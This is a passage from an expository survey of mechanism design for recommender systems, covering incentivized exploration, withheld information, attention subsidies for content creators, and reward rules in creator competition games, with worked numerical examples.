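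*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) sets out the simplest version. Two items, A and B, each have a fixed payoff that is the same for every user and unknown at the start. Users arrive one at a time, choose once and leave. They know how likely each possible payoff is and their own place in the queue, but not what earlier users chose or received. The platform sees all earlier choices and payoffs, wants to maximize users' average payoff, and commits in advance to a recommendation rule. It acts as Myerson's mediator, except that it collects no reports, because users have no private information.

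### The obedience condition

Item A has the higher average payoff, so the first user takes it and the platform learns what it pays. Suppose a later user hears "B". Either an earlier user has tried B and found it better than A, or nobody has tried it and the platform wants her to go first. She can't tell which. She obeys if B's payoff, *R*<sub>B</sub>, is on average at least as high as A's, *R*<sub>A</sub>, given that she heard "B". Splitting that average into the two cases gives the condition

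E[*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>; B has proved better] ≥ E[*R*<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>; she goes first],

where μ<sub>B</sub> is B's average payoff and each side counts all other cases as zero. Her expected gain from the platform's knowledge must cover her expected loss from being its experiment. The recommendation "A" needs no separate check. A is better on average overall, so if B is at least as good in the cases where she hears "B", A must be at least as good in the rest.

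Now suppose A's payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and B's anything from −5 to 5. The averages are 2 and 0. If the platform publishes the first user's payoff from A, the second user tries B only if that payoff was less than 0, which has probability 1/6. Otherwise every later user takes A, even if A's payoff is 0.5 and B's would have been 4.

If the platform reveals only its recommendation, it can recommend B to the second user whenever A's reward was at most 1, which happens with probability 1/3. When B is recommended, she infers that A's reward was between −1 and 1. A's average reward in that range is 0, the same as B's, so she has no reason to refuse. If the cut-off were 2, A's average would be 0.5 and she would choose A.

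The third user has more reason to obey. If A paid at most 1, the second user has already tried B, and half the time it beat A. Averaged over all cases, this knowledge is worth 0.42 to the third user. The platform can therefore also ask him to go first when A paid between 1 and some higher cut-off *c*, which costs him (*c*² − 1)/12 on average. The two sides are equal at *c* ≈ 2.46. (The article prints 3.23, but its own condition gives 2.46.) Repeating the calculation divides the experiment among five users:

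| User | Goes first with B if A paid | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 to 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 24% |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 18% |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 15% |
| 6 | 4.45 to 5 | 9% |

From the seventh user on, the platform knows both payoffs and recommends the better item. Those users get 2.6 on average, compared with about 2.25 under full disclosure and 2 if the platform tells them nothing. Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of experimenters stays bounded however many users there are. In this example, the experiments remaining after the second user reduce payoffs by 2 in total, and each later user can bear at least 0.42 of that loss. So the average loss per user, relative to a platform that could give orders, shrinks towards zero as the number of users grows.

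The table assumes a very large number of users. With fewer users, some experiments aren't worth making. If A's value turned out to be 4, a user who tries B instead loses 4 on average, and the experiment is worth only 0.05 to each later user, so more than 80 users must follow to justify it.

The scheme also works only if A's reward might turn out to be lower than B's average. Otherwise every user would know that everyone before her had taken A, and no rule could persuade her to do otherwise. A platform with a budget should spend it on the second user, because a payment worth 2 would persuade her to try B whatever A's reward turned out to be. The platform can also test B immediately if users don't know their place in the queue, since each user is probably late in it and so has the same interest as the average user.

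Kremer and colleagues cite the navigation app Waze, whose president acknowledged that it sometimes sends a driver down a road because it lacks information about that road. So at least one large platform experiments on its users, though we can't infer from this whether drivers comply for the reasons in the model.

### Noisy and slow feedback

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) allows for noisy payoffs, as when one meal doesn't settle whether a restaurant is good. It shows how to turn any *bandit algorithm*, a standard method for deciding when to try an uncertain option and when to stick with the best one so far, into a recommendation rule that users will follow. The conversion multiplies the algorithm's *regret*, its total shortfall compared with always choosing the best item, by a constant.

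Slivkins (2024) explains a simple form of the method, which he calls hidden persuasion, in *Exploration and Persuasion*. The first users all get A. After that, each user has a small probability ε of receiving an experimental recommendation, and otherwise receives the item that looks best on the evidence. In the running example, suppose the platform has learned A's payoff but knows nothing about B. It then honestly recommends B only when A's payoff is below 0, which raises the user's payoff by 1/12 averaged over all cases. An experimental recommendation of B lowers her payoff by 2 on average. She follows a recommendation of B if (1 − ε)/12 is at least 2ε, so ε can be at most 1/25.

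The platform therefore starts out learning about 25 times more slowly than one that could give orders. Slivkins calls this slowdown the "price of incentives". It doesn't grow with the number of users, but it depends heavily on their beliefs. If A's worst possible payoff were −0.1 instead of −1, the limit on ε would drop to 1 in 2,500. *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (Simchowitz and Slivkins, 2021) extends the approach to users who each make a series of connected decisions, using an algorithm that eventually explores every situation a user could reach.

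Che and Hörner (2017), in *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning*, study a product whose quality becomes known gradually. They call a recommendation "spam" if the platform has no evidence to support it. As a numerical example, suppose a new film has a 40% chance of being good. A good film is worth 1 to a viewer, a bad one is worth nothing, and watching takes time worth 0.5, so viewers will watch only if they think the film has at least a 50% chance of being good. The platform's own research has a 25% chance of confirming that a good film is good, and it never confirms a bad one.

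There is thus a 10% chance of good news, in which case the platform recommends the film to everyone. If no news arrives, the chance that the film is good falls to one in three, but the platform can still recommend it to a third of users. In every 100 cases, a given user receives 10 recommendations based on good news and 30 made without news. The film is good in all 10 of the first group and in 10 of the second, so 20 of the 40 recommendations are for a good film, exactly the 50% she needs to follow the advice. This experiment raises total welfare only if more users arrive later than are present at the start.

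In the full model, the platform has to send little spam at first, because good news is unlikely to have arrived just after a film's release and users distrust a recommendation. As time passes, it becomes more plausible that someone has confirmed the film's quality, so the platform can send more spam. It stops sending spam once the lack of news has made it too pessimistic about the film. The slow start causes a loss that remains however many users there are, whereas in Kremer and colleagues' model the average loss disappears in a large crowd.

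The platform's own research produces evidence directly and also makes its recommendations believable. Experimentation can begin only if the platform does some research, some enthusiasts would watch the film anyway, or some naive users follow every recommendation. When it depends on naive users, Che and Hörner find that the best policy is to recommend the film to everyone at first, even though sophisticated users will ignore the recommendation. Public ratings work less well than private recommendations, because if everyone can see that the platform recommended the film to only a third of users, they know that no good news has arrived.

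### Users who learn from one another

Even private recommendations may leak, because people see what their friends choose. In the running example, suppose the third user is told to take B but sees that the second user took A. He can work out that A's reward was more than 1, so nobody has tried B and he is being asked to test it. He takes A instead. *Economic Recommendation Systems* (Bahar, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2015) shows that the earlier schemes can fail even if each user sees only the previous user's choice.

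Their solution is to pick experimenters who can't see one another, directly or through a shared acquaintance. The platform recommends B to each one if A's payoff was below B's average or fell in a narrow band assigned to that user. Including the low payoffs makes each recommendation acceptable without relying on what earlier users found. In the running example, this takes 25 experimenters instead of five, plus other users whom the platform sends to A while it looks for suitable experimenters.

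Bahar and colleagues also show how much users can see of each other's choices without breaking the method. Suppose at most *N*<sup>β</sup> of *N* users have more than *N*<sup>α</sup> connections each. The average loss still approaches zero as *N* grows if 2α + β is less than 1, and this bound can't be relaxed in general. If nobody is exceptionally well connected, each user can have somewhat fewer than √*N* connections. In a network of a million, that means somewhat fewer than 1,000, though this is only a rough guide because the result concerns very large *N*. If everybody sees everybody else's choices, no obedient scheme can guarantee finding the better item in cases like the running example.

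Users may also have information that the platform doesn't know they have. In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) give an example in which item A has a reward between 0 and 1, item B has a 40% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gives nothing, and each user has a 50% chance of privately seeing the whole history. If A's reward was more than 0.4, an informed user will refuse to be the first to try B. The platform can't tell who is informed, so the only recommendation that everyone would follow is A, and B remains untried. If it could tell, it would test B on uninformed users.

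Chakarov and colleagues then drop the requirement that users obey. They assume only that a user avoids an item if another is at least as good in every case she considers possible and better in some. In the same example, a platform that sends well-chosen messages instead of recommendations can shrink the average loss to zero. They also construct cases where no messages achieve this.

### Beliefs, commitment and reasoning

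These schemes depend on users and the platform sharing beliefs about untested items, and small disagreements can matter. Suppose the second user in the running example thinks B averages −0.5 instead of 0. On hearing "B" she still infers that A averages 0, so she takes A every time. The platform expected to test B a third of the time but never tests it, which is worse than full disclosure. A cut-off of 0 would have persuaded her to take B, but a platform that allows for doubts like hers has to experiment less.

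Ties are a related weakness, since the second user was exactly indifferent and might have chosen A. A cut-off slightly below 1 solves the problem here, but Chakarov and colleagues show that in some other cases no adjustment works, and learning is possible only if indifferent users follow the advice.

The platform must also keep to its rule when it would prefer not to. If A turned out to be worth 3, the platform would like to test B on the second user instead of waiting for the fourth. But if users expect it to recommend B regardless of A's value, they will ignore the recommendation. Che and Hörner argue that a platform can earn trust by limiting how many items it recommends. The music service Pandora had such a limit because musicologists classified each song by hand, which took about 20 minutes.

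Che and Hörner also assume that the platform wants what is best for users, which they consider reasonable for subscription services that need people to stay. A company selling its own product has different incentives. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models a monopolist that makes personalised recommendations to buyers with varied tastes, and identifies conditions under which it recommends purchases that reduce total welfare. Hiding information makes this harder to detect, because a user can't tell from a single recommendation whether it is a useful experiment or a sales pitch.

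It is also doubtful that many users reason this way. Slivkins points out that people may dislike risk, resent being singled out for an experiment, or refuse advice given without evidence. He describes work by Nicole Immorlica and others in which the platform shows each user a selection of past results instead of only a recommendation. This method performs close to the best possible, and it requires assumptions only about how people respond to a fixed set of past results. Nearly all of these models also assume that each user visits only once, so they leave out people who choose items partly to influence what they are shown later.

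### The objection to withholding information

Suppose A turned out to be worth 0.8 and the platform recommends B to the second user. The platform knows that A has the higher expected value for her but doesn't tell her. She agreed only to use a recommender, and she may never return to benefit from what others discover.

In the running example, the scheme leaves early users worse off than full disclosure would. Under full disclosure, the second user would get 2.08 on average and later users about 2.25. Under the scheme, users 2 to 5 get exactly 2, no more than if they had ignored the platform and taken A, and user 6 gets 2.17. Together these five lose about 0.93, but each later user gains 0.35, so three later users are enough for the total gain to exceed the loss. *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, presents his work with Che as a way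 to build systems that benefit users as a group although some bear a heavier burden.

Defenders of the scheme can reply that full disclosure may stop people from learning at all. Kremer and colleagues give the example of an Israeli court that ordered the government to publish the results of child liver transplants in public hospitals. The evidence was far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad, and the operations in Israel almost stopped. A platform could also withhold results without deceiving users about its policy. The theory requires users to know the rule, so the platform could publish it and keep only the individual results private.

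This reply is most convincing for small choices that people make often. Someone who picks thousands of songs will occasionally be recommended an untested one, but will usually benefit from what other people have already tried. The reply is much weaker for a patient who chooses a surgeon once and could suffer a serious loss with nothing in return. The two cases look the same in the mathematics, which includes only the average payoff.

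Even by that standard, secrecy isn't always best. *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, a Microsoft talk abstract on an earlier version of Che and Hörner's work, notes that full transparency may be optimal if the platform can't observe users' costs or if users choose when to ask for a recommendation. Slivkins also cites results in which full disclosure works well because users' tastes differ, though those results need strong assumptions. If some users would choose B because it suits their tastes, the platform doesn't have to persuade others to test it.

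### Learned mechanisms without payments

So far, users have had no private information to report. But a driver using a navigation app knows her own destination, and her best route depends on where everyone else is going. She could lie about her destination, ignore the recommended route, or not use the app. In *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) train neural networks to design recommendations for such situations, in which people with private information interact over many steps. The system asks each person once for their private information (their "type") and then gives them a complete plan of action.

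Without payments, they see no hope of a mechanism that always achieves the highest total utility and leaves nobody a reason to lie or disobey. They therefore maximize

total utility − λ₁ × (gain from lying or disobeying) − λ₂ × (gain from staying out),

where each gain is the most a participant could expect from that kind of deviation, summed over participants. Lying and disobeying share a term because they work best together. A driver might name a false destination to clear other cars from a road, and then take that road herself.

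Suppose everyone is willing to take part, and the designer must choose between two plans. The first gives total utility of 100 but lets people gain 8 by lying, while the second gives 95 but lets them gain only 1. If λ₁ is 1, the plans score 92 and 94, so the designer chooses the second. If λ₁ is 0.5, they score 96 and 94.5, so the designer chooses the first. A payment could have removed the incentive to lie while keeping the plan with higher utility. Without payments, the designer has to give up some welfare or accept some dishonesty, and the theory doesn't determine the value of λ₁.

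During training, one network proposes plans, others estimate how much each participant could gain by deviating, and the first adjusts its plans to reduce those gains. Guresti and colleagues make all recommendations public, so their scheme doesn't depend on secrecy as the earlier ones do. To discourage people from staying out, it gives everyone else plans that punish those who do. The others may not want to carry out the punishment, and Guresti and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't ensure they will.

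Guresti and colleagues compared their method with three standard algorithms that maximize total utility and ignore incentives. In repeated versions of two classic games, Chicken and Stag Hunt, their method generally achieved somewhat lower total utility but left people less to gain from deviating. In Chicken, the incentive to lie was several times larger under the standard algorithms. In a lane-changing game with 15 or 30 drivers, the method improved incentives and usually raised total utility. In two traffic-congestion games with 10 drivers, it improved incentives every time but had mixed effects on total utility. They suspect that the gains in utility came from searching for deviations, which exposed the system to situations it would otherwise have missed.

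All of these tests used simulators with at most 30 participants, a few possible types and known probabilities for each. A feed has millions of users whose tastes the platform can only estimate. The guarantees are also approximate and hold on average over types, so a mechanism can score well even if a few participants could still gain a lot by lying.

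## User attention as payment to content creators

The mechanisms in the last section choose among items of fixed quality. On a social media platform, creators decide how much work to put into each post or video, and the platform can reward good work by recommending it to more people. Creators value that audience mainly for the income it brings them from outside the platform. The research firm EMARKETER projects that sponsored content will supply 59% of US social media creators' revenue in 2026, compared with 24% from platform payouts. But the platform also sells its users' attention to advertisers, and users will leave if the feed isn't worth their time.

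In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) work out how an advertising-funded platform should divide attention between these uses. They extend Myerson's methods to a feed in which users pay no money and, at first, creators receive none.

### Creators, users and their constraints

Each creator works in one category, such as sport or cooking, and makes one item. Effort *e* produces quality *q* = θ*e*, where θ is the creator's ability. If *X* users watch the item, the creator's payoff is *u*(*X*) − *e*. The function *u* increases with audience size and covers everything a creator gets from being seen, including sponsorships, sales and satisfaction.

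Each user likes one category. An item of quality *q* in that category gives her *vq* − *c*, where *v* is how much she values quality and *c* is the cost of the attention she spends. An advertisement, or an item from another category, gives her −*c*. The platform earns a fixed amount per ad viewed and aims to maximize ad revenue. It knows everyone's category and can measure each item's quality, but only creators know their abilities and only users know their values.

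Let *Q* be the total quality a user receives in her own category and *A* the total attention she spends, including on ads and on items from other categories. Her payoff is *vQ* − *cA*. This is quasi-linear utility with attention in place of money, and it is the reason Myerson's methods still work. The platform's plan must satisfy four constraints, in which θ′ and *v*′ stand for any false report:

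| | Honesty | Willingness to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of ability θ | *u*(*X*(θ)) − *e*(θ) ≥ *u*(*X*(θ′)) − θ′*e*(θ′)/θ | *u*(*X*(θ)) − *e*(θ) ≥ 0 |
| User of value *v* | *vQ*(*v*) − *cA*(*v*) ≥ *vQ*(*v*′) − *cA*(*v*′) | *vQ*(*v*) − *cA*(*v*) ≥ 0 |

A creator with true ability θ who claims ability θ′ must deliver the quality the platform expects at θ′, which takes effort θ′*e*(θ′)/θ. A user's participation constraint applies to her whole feed, so she may lose on some items if she gains enough on others.

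A platform can give creators a reason to make an effort by recommending only items that meet a minimum quality standard. If it showed cooking fans every cooking video regardless of quality, creators would have no such reason, and users would leave. The platform can strengthen the incentive by setting a second, higher standard and recommending items that meet it to users outside the category.

### Why the platform recommends items that some users dislike

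It is easiest to start with a platform that knows everyone's ability and value. It can ask each creator for effort worth exactly *u*(*X*), and show each user ads until she is indifferent between staying and leaving. Ad revenue is then proportional to the total surplus that users get from content, so the platform maximizes that surplus. It recommends an item to a user if

(*vq* − *c*) + *u*′(*X*) · θ · *V* > 0,

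where *V* is the sum of the values of all the users in the item's category who watch it. The first term is the surplus from this particular match. The second is the effect on everyone else. One more viewer raises the creator's reward by *u*′(*X*), he puts in that much more effort, quality rises by θ times the extra effort, and everyone in the category who watches the item benefits.

For example, let *c* = 1 and suppose a creator's quality always equals half the size of his audience. Two users in his category value quality at 1.5, and a third values it at 0.5.

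| Who watches | Quality | Payoff to each watcher | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user with value 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Both users with value 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All three | 1.5 | 1.25, 1.25 and −0.25 | 2.25 |
| All three and an outsider | 2.0 | 2, 2, 0 and −1 | 3.00 |

The third user loses 0.25 by watching this item, so a recommender that considered each user separately would not show it to her. But her attention raises quality by half a unit, which is worth 0.75 to each of the other two users. The platform must make up her loss with better items or fewer ads elsewhere in her feed, but it can then show 2.25 units of ads in total, compared with 1.00 if only the first two users watch. It can do even better by recommending the item to someone with no interest in the category.

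Chen and colleagues call such recommendations *attention subsidies*. These subsidies can exist only if users can't pick out the items they want and skip the rest. They raise the total surplus from content, but a platform with full information takes all of it back through ads.

### The attention cliff

In the first row of the table, even an enthusiastic user loses by watching alone, because a creator with one viewer makes little effort. Every creator in the model produces a loss if the audience is small enough, because quality shrinks towards zero with the audience. The total benefit is roughly audience times quality, so it falls faster than the cost, which is proportional to the audience. The platform therefore gives a creator either a substantial audience or none. In the example, suppose quality is the creator's ability, θ, times the audience, and ignore outsiders. A creator is then worth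 showing to all three users once θ exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. At that ability any smaller audience would produce a loss, so the creator's audience jumps from zero to three. Chen and colleagues call this jump the *attention cliff*.

Above the cliff, the platform adds viewers in order of how much they enjoy the item, starting with the users in the category who value quality most, then the rest of the category, and finally outsiders. If creators' rewards grow fast enough with their audience, a creator who gets above the cliff reaches his whole category at once. The ability he needs is then *c* divided by the product of *u*(β) and the users' average value, where β is the number of users in the category.

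Creators in small categories therefore face a higher bar. In one of the paper's numerical examples, abilities run evenly from 0 to 1, and users in all three categories value quality equally:

| Relative size of category | Ability needed to reach the category | Ability needed to reach outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

A creator in the smallest category must be about twice as able as one in the largest to be shown. The burden of subsidies can also be uneven. In another example, with two categories and a higher cost of attention, the platform uses up the entire surplus of users in the smaller category on items by creators in the larger one, so those users see no ads.

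### When abilities and values are private

A platform that doesn't know users' values can't adjust the ads to each person. In the three-user example without the outsider, the platform must remove 0.25 units of ads elsewhere in the third user's feed to get her to watch. But if it offers that deal, the other two will claim to value quality at 0.5 and take it too, and the platform will lose 0.75 units of ads in total. It does better to attach half a unit of ads to the item and let the third user decline. That yields 1.00 unit of ads, but quality falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The formal rule replaces each user's actual value with her virtual value, as in auction theory.

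For their main results, Chen and colleagues assume that the cost of attention is small and that all virtual values are positive, which rules out a case as extreme as this one. Under these assumptions, every included creator still reaches all the users in his category. Those users all get the same feed, and the user who values quality least determines how many ads it can carry.

Creators' private information causes a different loss. Suppose that reaching the whole category is worth 1 to a creator, and that the weakest creator the platform includes has ability 0.3. He puts in an effort of 1, produces quality 0.3 and breaks even. A creator of ability 0.6 can match that quality with an effort of 0.5 and keep the other 0.5 as profit. If the platform lowered its standard to admit creators of ability 0.2, both would cut their quality to 0.2. Including a weaker creator therefore lowers the quality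 of abler creators' items, which harms everyone who watches them. Under private information, the two-term rule gains a third term that subtracts this harm.

In the case that Chen and colleagues solve, the rule becomes simple. The platform chooses each creator's audience *X* to maximize

β · *v*<sub>min</sub> · Φ(θ) · *u*(*X*) − *cX*,

where *v*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest value in the category and Φ(θ) is the creator's virtual ability, defined like a virtual value. With full information, the average value and the actual ability θ would take their places.

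### The platform's choice and the users' best choice

Chen and colleagues compare the platform with a planner who has the same information but shows no ads and maximizes users' total surplus. If both know everything, they recommend the same content and differ only in who keeps the surplus. If abilities and values are private, the platform counts only the lowest user value, because it can't turn the rest into ads, while the planner counts the average. The planner therefore includes more creators and gives each one at least as large an audience. When creators' rewards grow more slowly as their audience expands, average quality in each category is also at least as high under the planner.

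The formulas allow a rough comparison of the two causes. Let abilities run evenly from 0 to 1 and users' values from 2 to 3, with a cost of attention of 0.1 and a reward of 0.5 for reaching the whole category:

| | Lowest ability included |
|---|---|
| Full information | 0.08 |
| Private information, users' surplus as the goal | 0.54 |
| Private information, ad revenue as the goal | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the exclusion comes from creators' private information, and very little from advertising. Virtual ability here is 2θ − 1, which is negative for the bottom half of creators, so both the platform and the planner exclude them however small the burden of attention is. The gap between platform and planner would be wider if that burden were larger or if the lowest value were further below the average. The planner excludes so many creators partly because it counts only users' surplus. A planner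 who also counted creators' payoffs would have a reason to include more of them.

The difference can decide whether a small category exists. With the same numbers, a category survives under full information if reaching all of it is worth more than 0.04 to its best creator, and under private information with ads if it is worth more than 0.05. A category worth 0.045 therefore survives only under full information, and only if the platform also recommends its creators to users outside the category, which makes the creators work harder. Without those recommendations, its best creator would produce quality of 0.045, and the least interested users would get 2 × 0.045 = 0.09 from an item, less than the 0.10 they give up by watching it. Other categories offer them nothing to make up for the loss.

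In a June 2026 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues infer from this result that privacy regulation limiting what a platform knows about its users leaves those users with more surplus, but may deprive them of some niche content. The argument applies only to categories close to the threshold. The proofs assume that giving attention is a small burden on users, and if the burden is small enough, every category survives.

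### A feed with a stopping point

This mechanism doesn't require creators to report their ability or users to report their values. The platform can announce how large an audience each level of quality will earn, and creators then choose the quality that suits their ability. It can also give users one feed per category, with the content that offers the best return on attention at the top, and let each user decide when to stop.

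Suppose a minute of attention is worth 1 to each user. The first ten minutes of a feed provide 1 unit of quality per minute, the next ten 0.6, and the last ten 0.3. A user who values quality at 1.2 per unit stops after ten minutes, because the next stretch is worth only 0.72 per minute to her. A user who values it at 2 stops after twenty, and one who values it at 4 watches all thirty. The platform mixes ads and off-topic items evenly into each stretch, so users can't watch the good part and leave before the ads.

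Chen and colleagues compare this to the infinite scroll of real apps. It also yields the testable prediction that items further down a feed will match the user less well and get less attention. In the case they fully solve, however, all users in a category receive the same bundle and stop at the same place. Users stop at different places only in a more general version, where some creators reach just part of their category.

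### When cash replaces exposure

Platforms such as YouTube and TikTok also pay some creators, so Chen and colleagues add cash to the model. Once a creator has reached every user in his category, the platform can reward him further with either money or views from users outside it, whichever costs less. Suppose a thousand more of these views are worth $5 to him, and the platform could earn $3 by showing those users ads instead. The platform gives him the views, because they cost it $3 and an equal cash reward would cost $5. If his audience is so large that another thousand views are worth only $2 to him, paying him $2 in cash is cheaper.

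If the value of extra views falls steadily as the audience grows, only the most able creators receive cash, and their exposure stops rising where payments begin. If the ad revenue from a thousand views rises from $3 to $4, the platform switches to cash sooner and shows users fewer off-topic items. Chen and colleagues point out that limits on targeted advertising could make recommendations less relevant, because they lower the value of an ad and so make it cheaper to reward creators with exposure.

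However, *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (Ichihashi, Jeon and Kim, 2026) finds that more profitable ads may weaken the incentive to invest in content quality. It models a platform that sells access to content and shows ads. Giving more people access increases the platform's ad revenue but reduces what it can charge those who would pay most. The model has no independent creators whose effort depends on exposure, so the two results describe different effects that could occur on the same platform.

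### Do creators work for attention?

Using attention as payment depends on creators responding to an audience. *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) tested this with two billion posts on Reddit, where most people are anonymous and the site pays them nothing. After one of their posts reached the top fifth for upvotes, people posted 183% more per day over the following month, relative to people whose posts had not. Among nine thousand TikTok creators, the increase was 190%, though some may have hoped for money. The first 20 upvotes had a large effect, and the next 200 added much less.

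Srinivasan also ran an experiment in which bots added comments written by a language model to randomly chosen Reddit posts. Receiving three comments led posters to write 15% more posts over the next week. Receiving six had no effect on average, apparently because poor-quality attention can discourage people. Other users disliked these comments more and accused the commenters of being bots more often.

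These results support the assumption that *u* rises with the audience, but Srinivasan's own model leads to different advice about weak content. In that model, quality is a matter of luck and people decide only whether to post. If they value the first few views highly enough, the platform should show some bad posts, because the promise of a few views attracts more people, some of whom will post something good. A planner who counted producers' enjoyment would show even more bad posts. In Chen and colleagues' model, a small audience for a weak creator is wasted, because his ability is fixed and he will make little effort. Srinivasan's model is probably the better fit for a forum where anyone might write one good post, and Chen and colleagues' for a video app with established creators.

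Creators also differ greatly in how much they respond to engagement. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyses an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users, in which the ranking system favoured the tweets of randomly chosen people for two weeks. One extra like, retweet or reply led the average person to spend 8.4 more seconds on Twitter over the next two weeks and to write 0.042 more tweets. The most responsive 1% spent an average of about 142 more seconds, compared with about 7 for everyone else. For at least a quarter of people, the estimated effect was negative. The most responsive people tended to have older accounts and more followers but to use Twitter less regularly.

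Mummalaneni and colleagues suggest building this into the ranking. Each post's score would be *s*(1 + λ*r*), where *s* is the chance that the reader engages with it, *r* is the author's response to one more engagement, and λ is a weight the platform chooses. Suppose a reader has a 5% chance of engaging with a post by a typical author and a 4% chance with one by an author in the top 1%. If λ is 0.1, the scores are 0.051 and 0.049, and the typical author's post ranks first. If λ is 0.2, the scores are 0.051 and 0.059, and the order reverses. The formula resembles Chen and colleagues' two-term rule, but their second term measures how much other users gain from a creator's extra effort, while this one measures the author's extra time on the platform, which may benefit nobody else.

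### What the results depend on

Myerson's methods work only when each person's private information is a single number. Chen and colleagues meet this condition by assuming that users get nothing from items outside their category and that all creators want attention equally. They relax the first assumption in a numerical example where users enjoy other categories between 20% and 65% as much as their own, and both the cliff and the subsidies remain. The second assumption is harder to defend after the Twitter experiment. If creators differ in both ability and how much they want attention, a platform that sees mediocre work can't tell which one the creator lacks, and a larger audience would help in only one of the two cases.

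The platform must also observe quality. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that platforms test new items on small random groups of users and infer quality from their engagement. Creators will then work to raise whatever the test measures. If a misleading headline raises engagement as much as an hour of editing does, the mechanism rewards both equally, and for the headline, the second term of the rule counts a benefit that users never receive.

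A constant cost makes attention behave like money, but the third hour of scrolling probably costs more than the first. In an example with rising costs, the cliff and the subsidies remain, but creators now compete with one another. When the number of creators grows by half, the share who get any exposure falls from 50% to 37.5%. These numerical checks all assume that the platform knows everyone's ability and value, so they don't show whether the results under private information are equally robust.

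The model also gives every user the same *c*. This doesn't affect predictions of behaviour, because a user with *v* = 3 and *c* = 2 makes the same choices as one with *v* = 1.5 and *c* = 1. But it does affect the total when the planner adds up surplus. An item of quality 1 gives the first user 1 unit and the second 0.5, but rescaling the first user to *c* = 1 makes both count as 0.5. Treating a minute of attention as the same sacrifice for everyone is an interpersonal comparison, just as treating a dollar as equally valuable to everyone is.

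### Limiting how much each user receives

Chen and colleagues' platform fills the feed with ads and off-topic items until its least interested users are ready to leave. McFadden (2024), in *A Mechanism for Optimizing Media Recommender Systems*, starts from the opposite concern, that a source which sends too much will lose attention. Users decide how much to watch or read based on the rate *q* at which they receive value. At rate *q*, a user is willing to take in *M*(*q*) items, and the source sends *N*. The source sends its best items first, so a larger *N* lowers *q*. The best volume is exactly what the user is willing to take in, *N* = *M*(*q*).

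Suppose, using invented numbers, that a source sending *N* items a week gives a user an average value of 5 − *N*/20 per item, and that she will look at up to 20 items for each unit of average value. If the source sends 80 items, the average is 1 and she looks at only 20. If it sends 30, the average is 3.5 and she looks at all 30, though she would have looked at up to 70. If it sends 50, the average is 2.5 and she looks at all 50, which is the most attention the source can get from her.

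The two models treat the harm from an unwanted item differently. In Chen and colleagues' model, the item lowers the user's utility by *c*, and the platform can make up the loss elsewhere in the feed. In McFadden's, it also lowers the rate of value of everything the source sends, and the user responds by giving less attention overall. A source that understands this has a selfish reason to send fewer unwanted items. McFadden also argues that participation can replace a common monetary measure and makes it easier to add up different people's utilities. But participation measures how much attention people give, and two users who each look at 50 items may benefit from them very differently.

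McFadden acknowledges that the mechanism can fail when several producers share one audience or when users are captive. When several producers share an audience, each gets the full benefit of sending one more item, but they all share the harm from lowering the user's rate of value, so together they send too much. Captive users keep watching even when the rate is low, so the source has no reason to hold back.

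## Reward rules for competing creators

In Chen and colleagues' model, each creator works in a fixed category and decides only how hard to work. Many real creators also decide what to make. A cook can film quick pasta recipes for a large audience or fermentation for a small one, and the choice depends partly on the reward for each. So a platform's reward formula, whether it offers cash or exposure, influences which subjects creators cover.

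Economists and computer scientists study this choice as a *creator competition game*. Each creator picks an item to make, at some cost. A match score between 0 and 1 measures how well the item suits each user. For each user, the platform's reward rule turns the creators' match scores into a reward for each creator. A creator's payoff is their total reward across all users minus the cost of the item. An equilibrium is *pure* if each creator settles on one item instead of choosing at random.

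*Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out a general version. A user's utility is *r*₁σ₁ + *r*₂σ₂ + …, where σ₁ is the highest match score, σ₂ is the next, and the weights *r* get smaller down the list because users give most attention to the top item. Social welfare is the utility of users and creators minus what the platform pays out. The rewards in creators' utility cancel against the platform's payout, which leaves users' utility minus the cost of making the items.

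### When every creator serves the largest group

Most platforms that share revenue pay roughly in proportion to views or engagement. Yao and colleagues call such rules *merit-based* if they have three properties:

- An item that doesn't suit a user at all earns nothing from that user, and a perfect match with no competition earns something.
- An item with a higher match score earns at least as much as one with a lower score.
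- A creator never earns more because a rival's item has improved.

A rule is also *monotone* if the total reward paid for a user never falls when any creator's match score rises. Paying for exposure and paying for engagement both meet all these conditions.

Suppose there are 10 creators and 20 users. Eleven users like football, and the other nine each have an interest that nobody else shares. A creator can serve one interest perfectly at no cost, and each user watches one item. For every user who finds a match, the platform pays $1, split equally among the creators who suit that user. If all ten creators cover football, each earns $1.10. A creator who switched to one of the other interests would earn $1, so nobody switches, and nine users have nothing to watch. Total user utility is 11, when it could be 20.

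Yao and colleagues consider games with *n* creators, *n* + 1 users in the largest group and *n* − 1 other users who each have a different interest. They prove that under every merit-based monotone rule, the only equilibrium in these games has all creators serving the largest group. If users look at the top *K* items, welfare in a large game is at most *K*/(*K* + 1) of the best possible, so at least half is lost when users look at one item and at least a sixth when they look at five.

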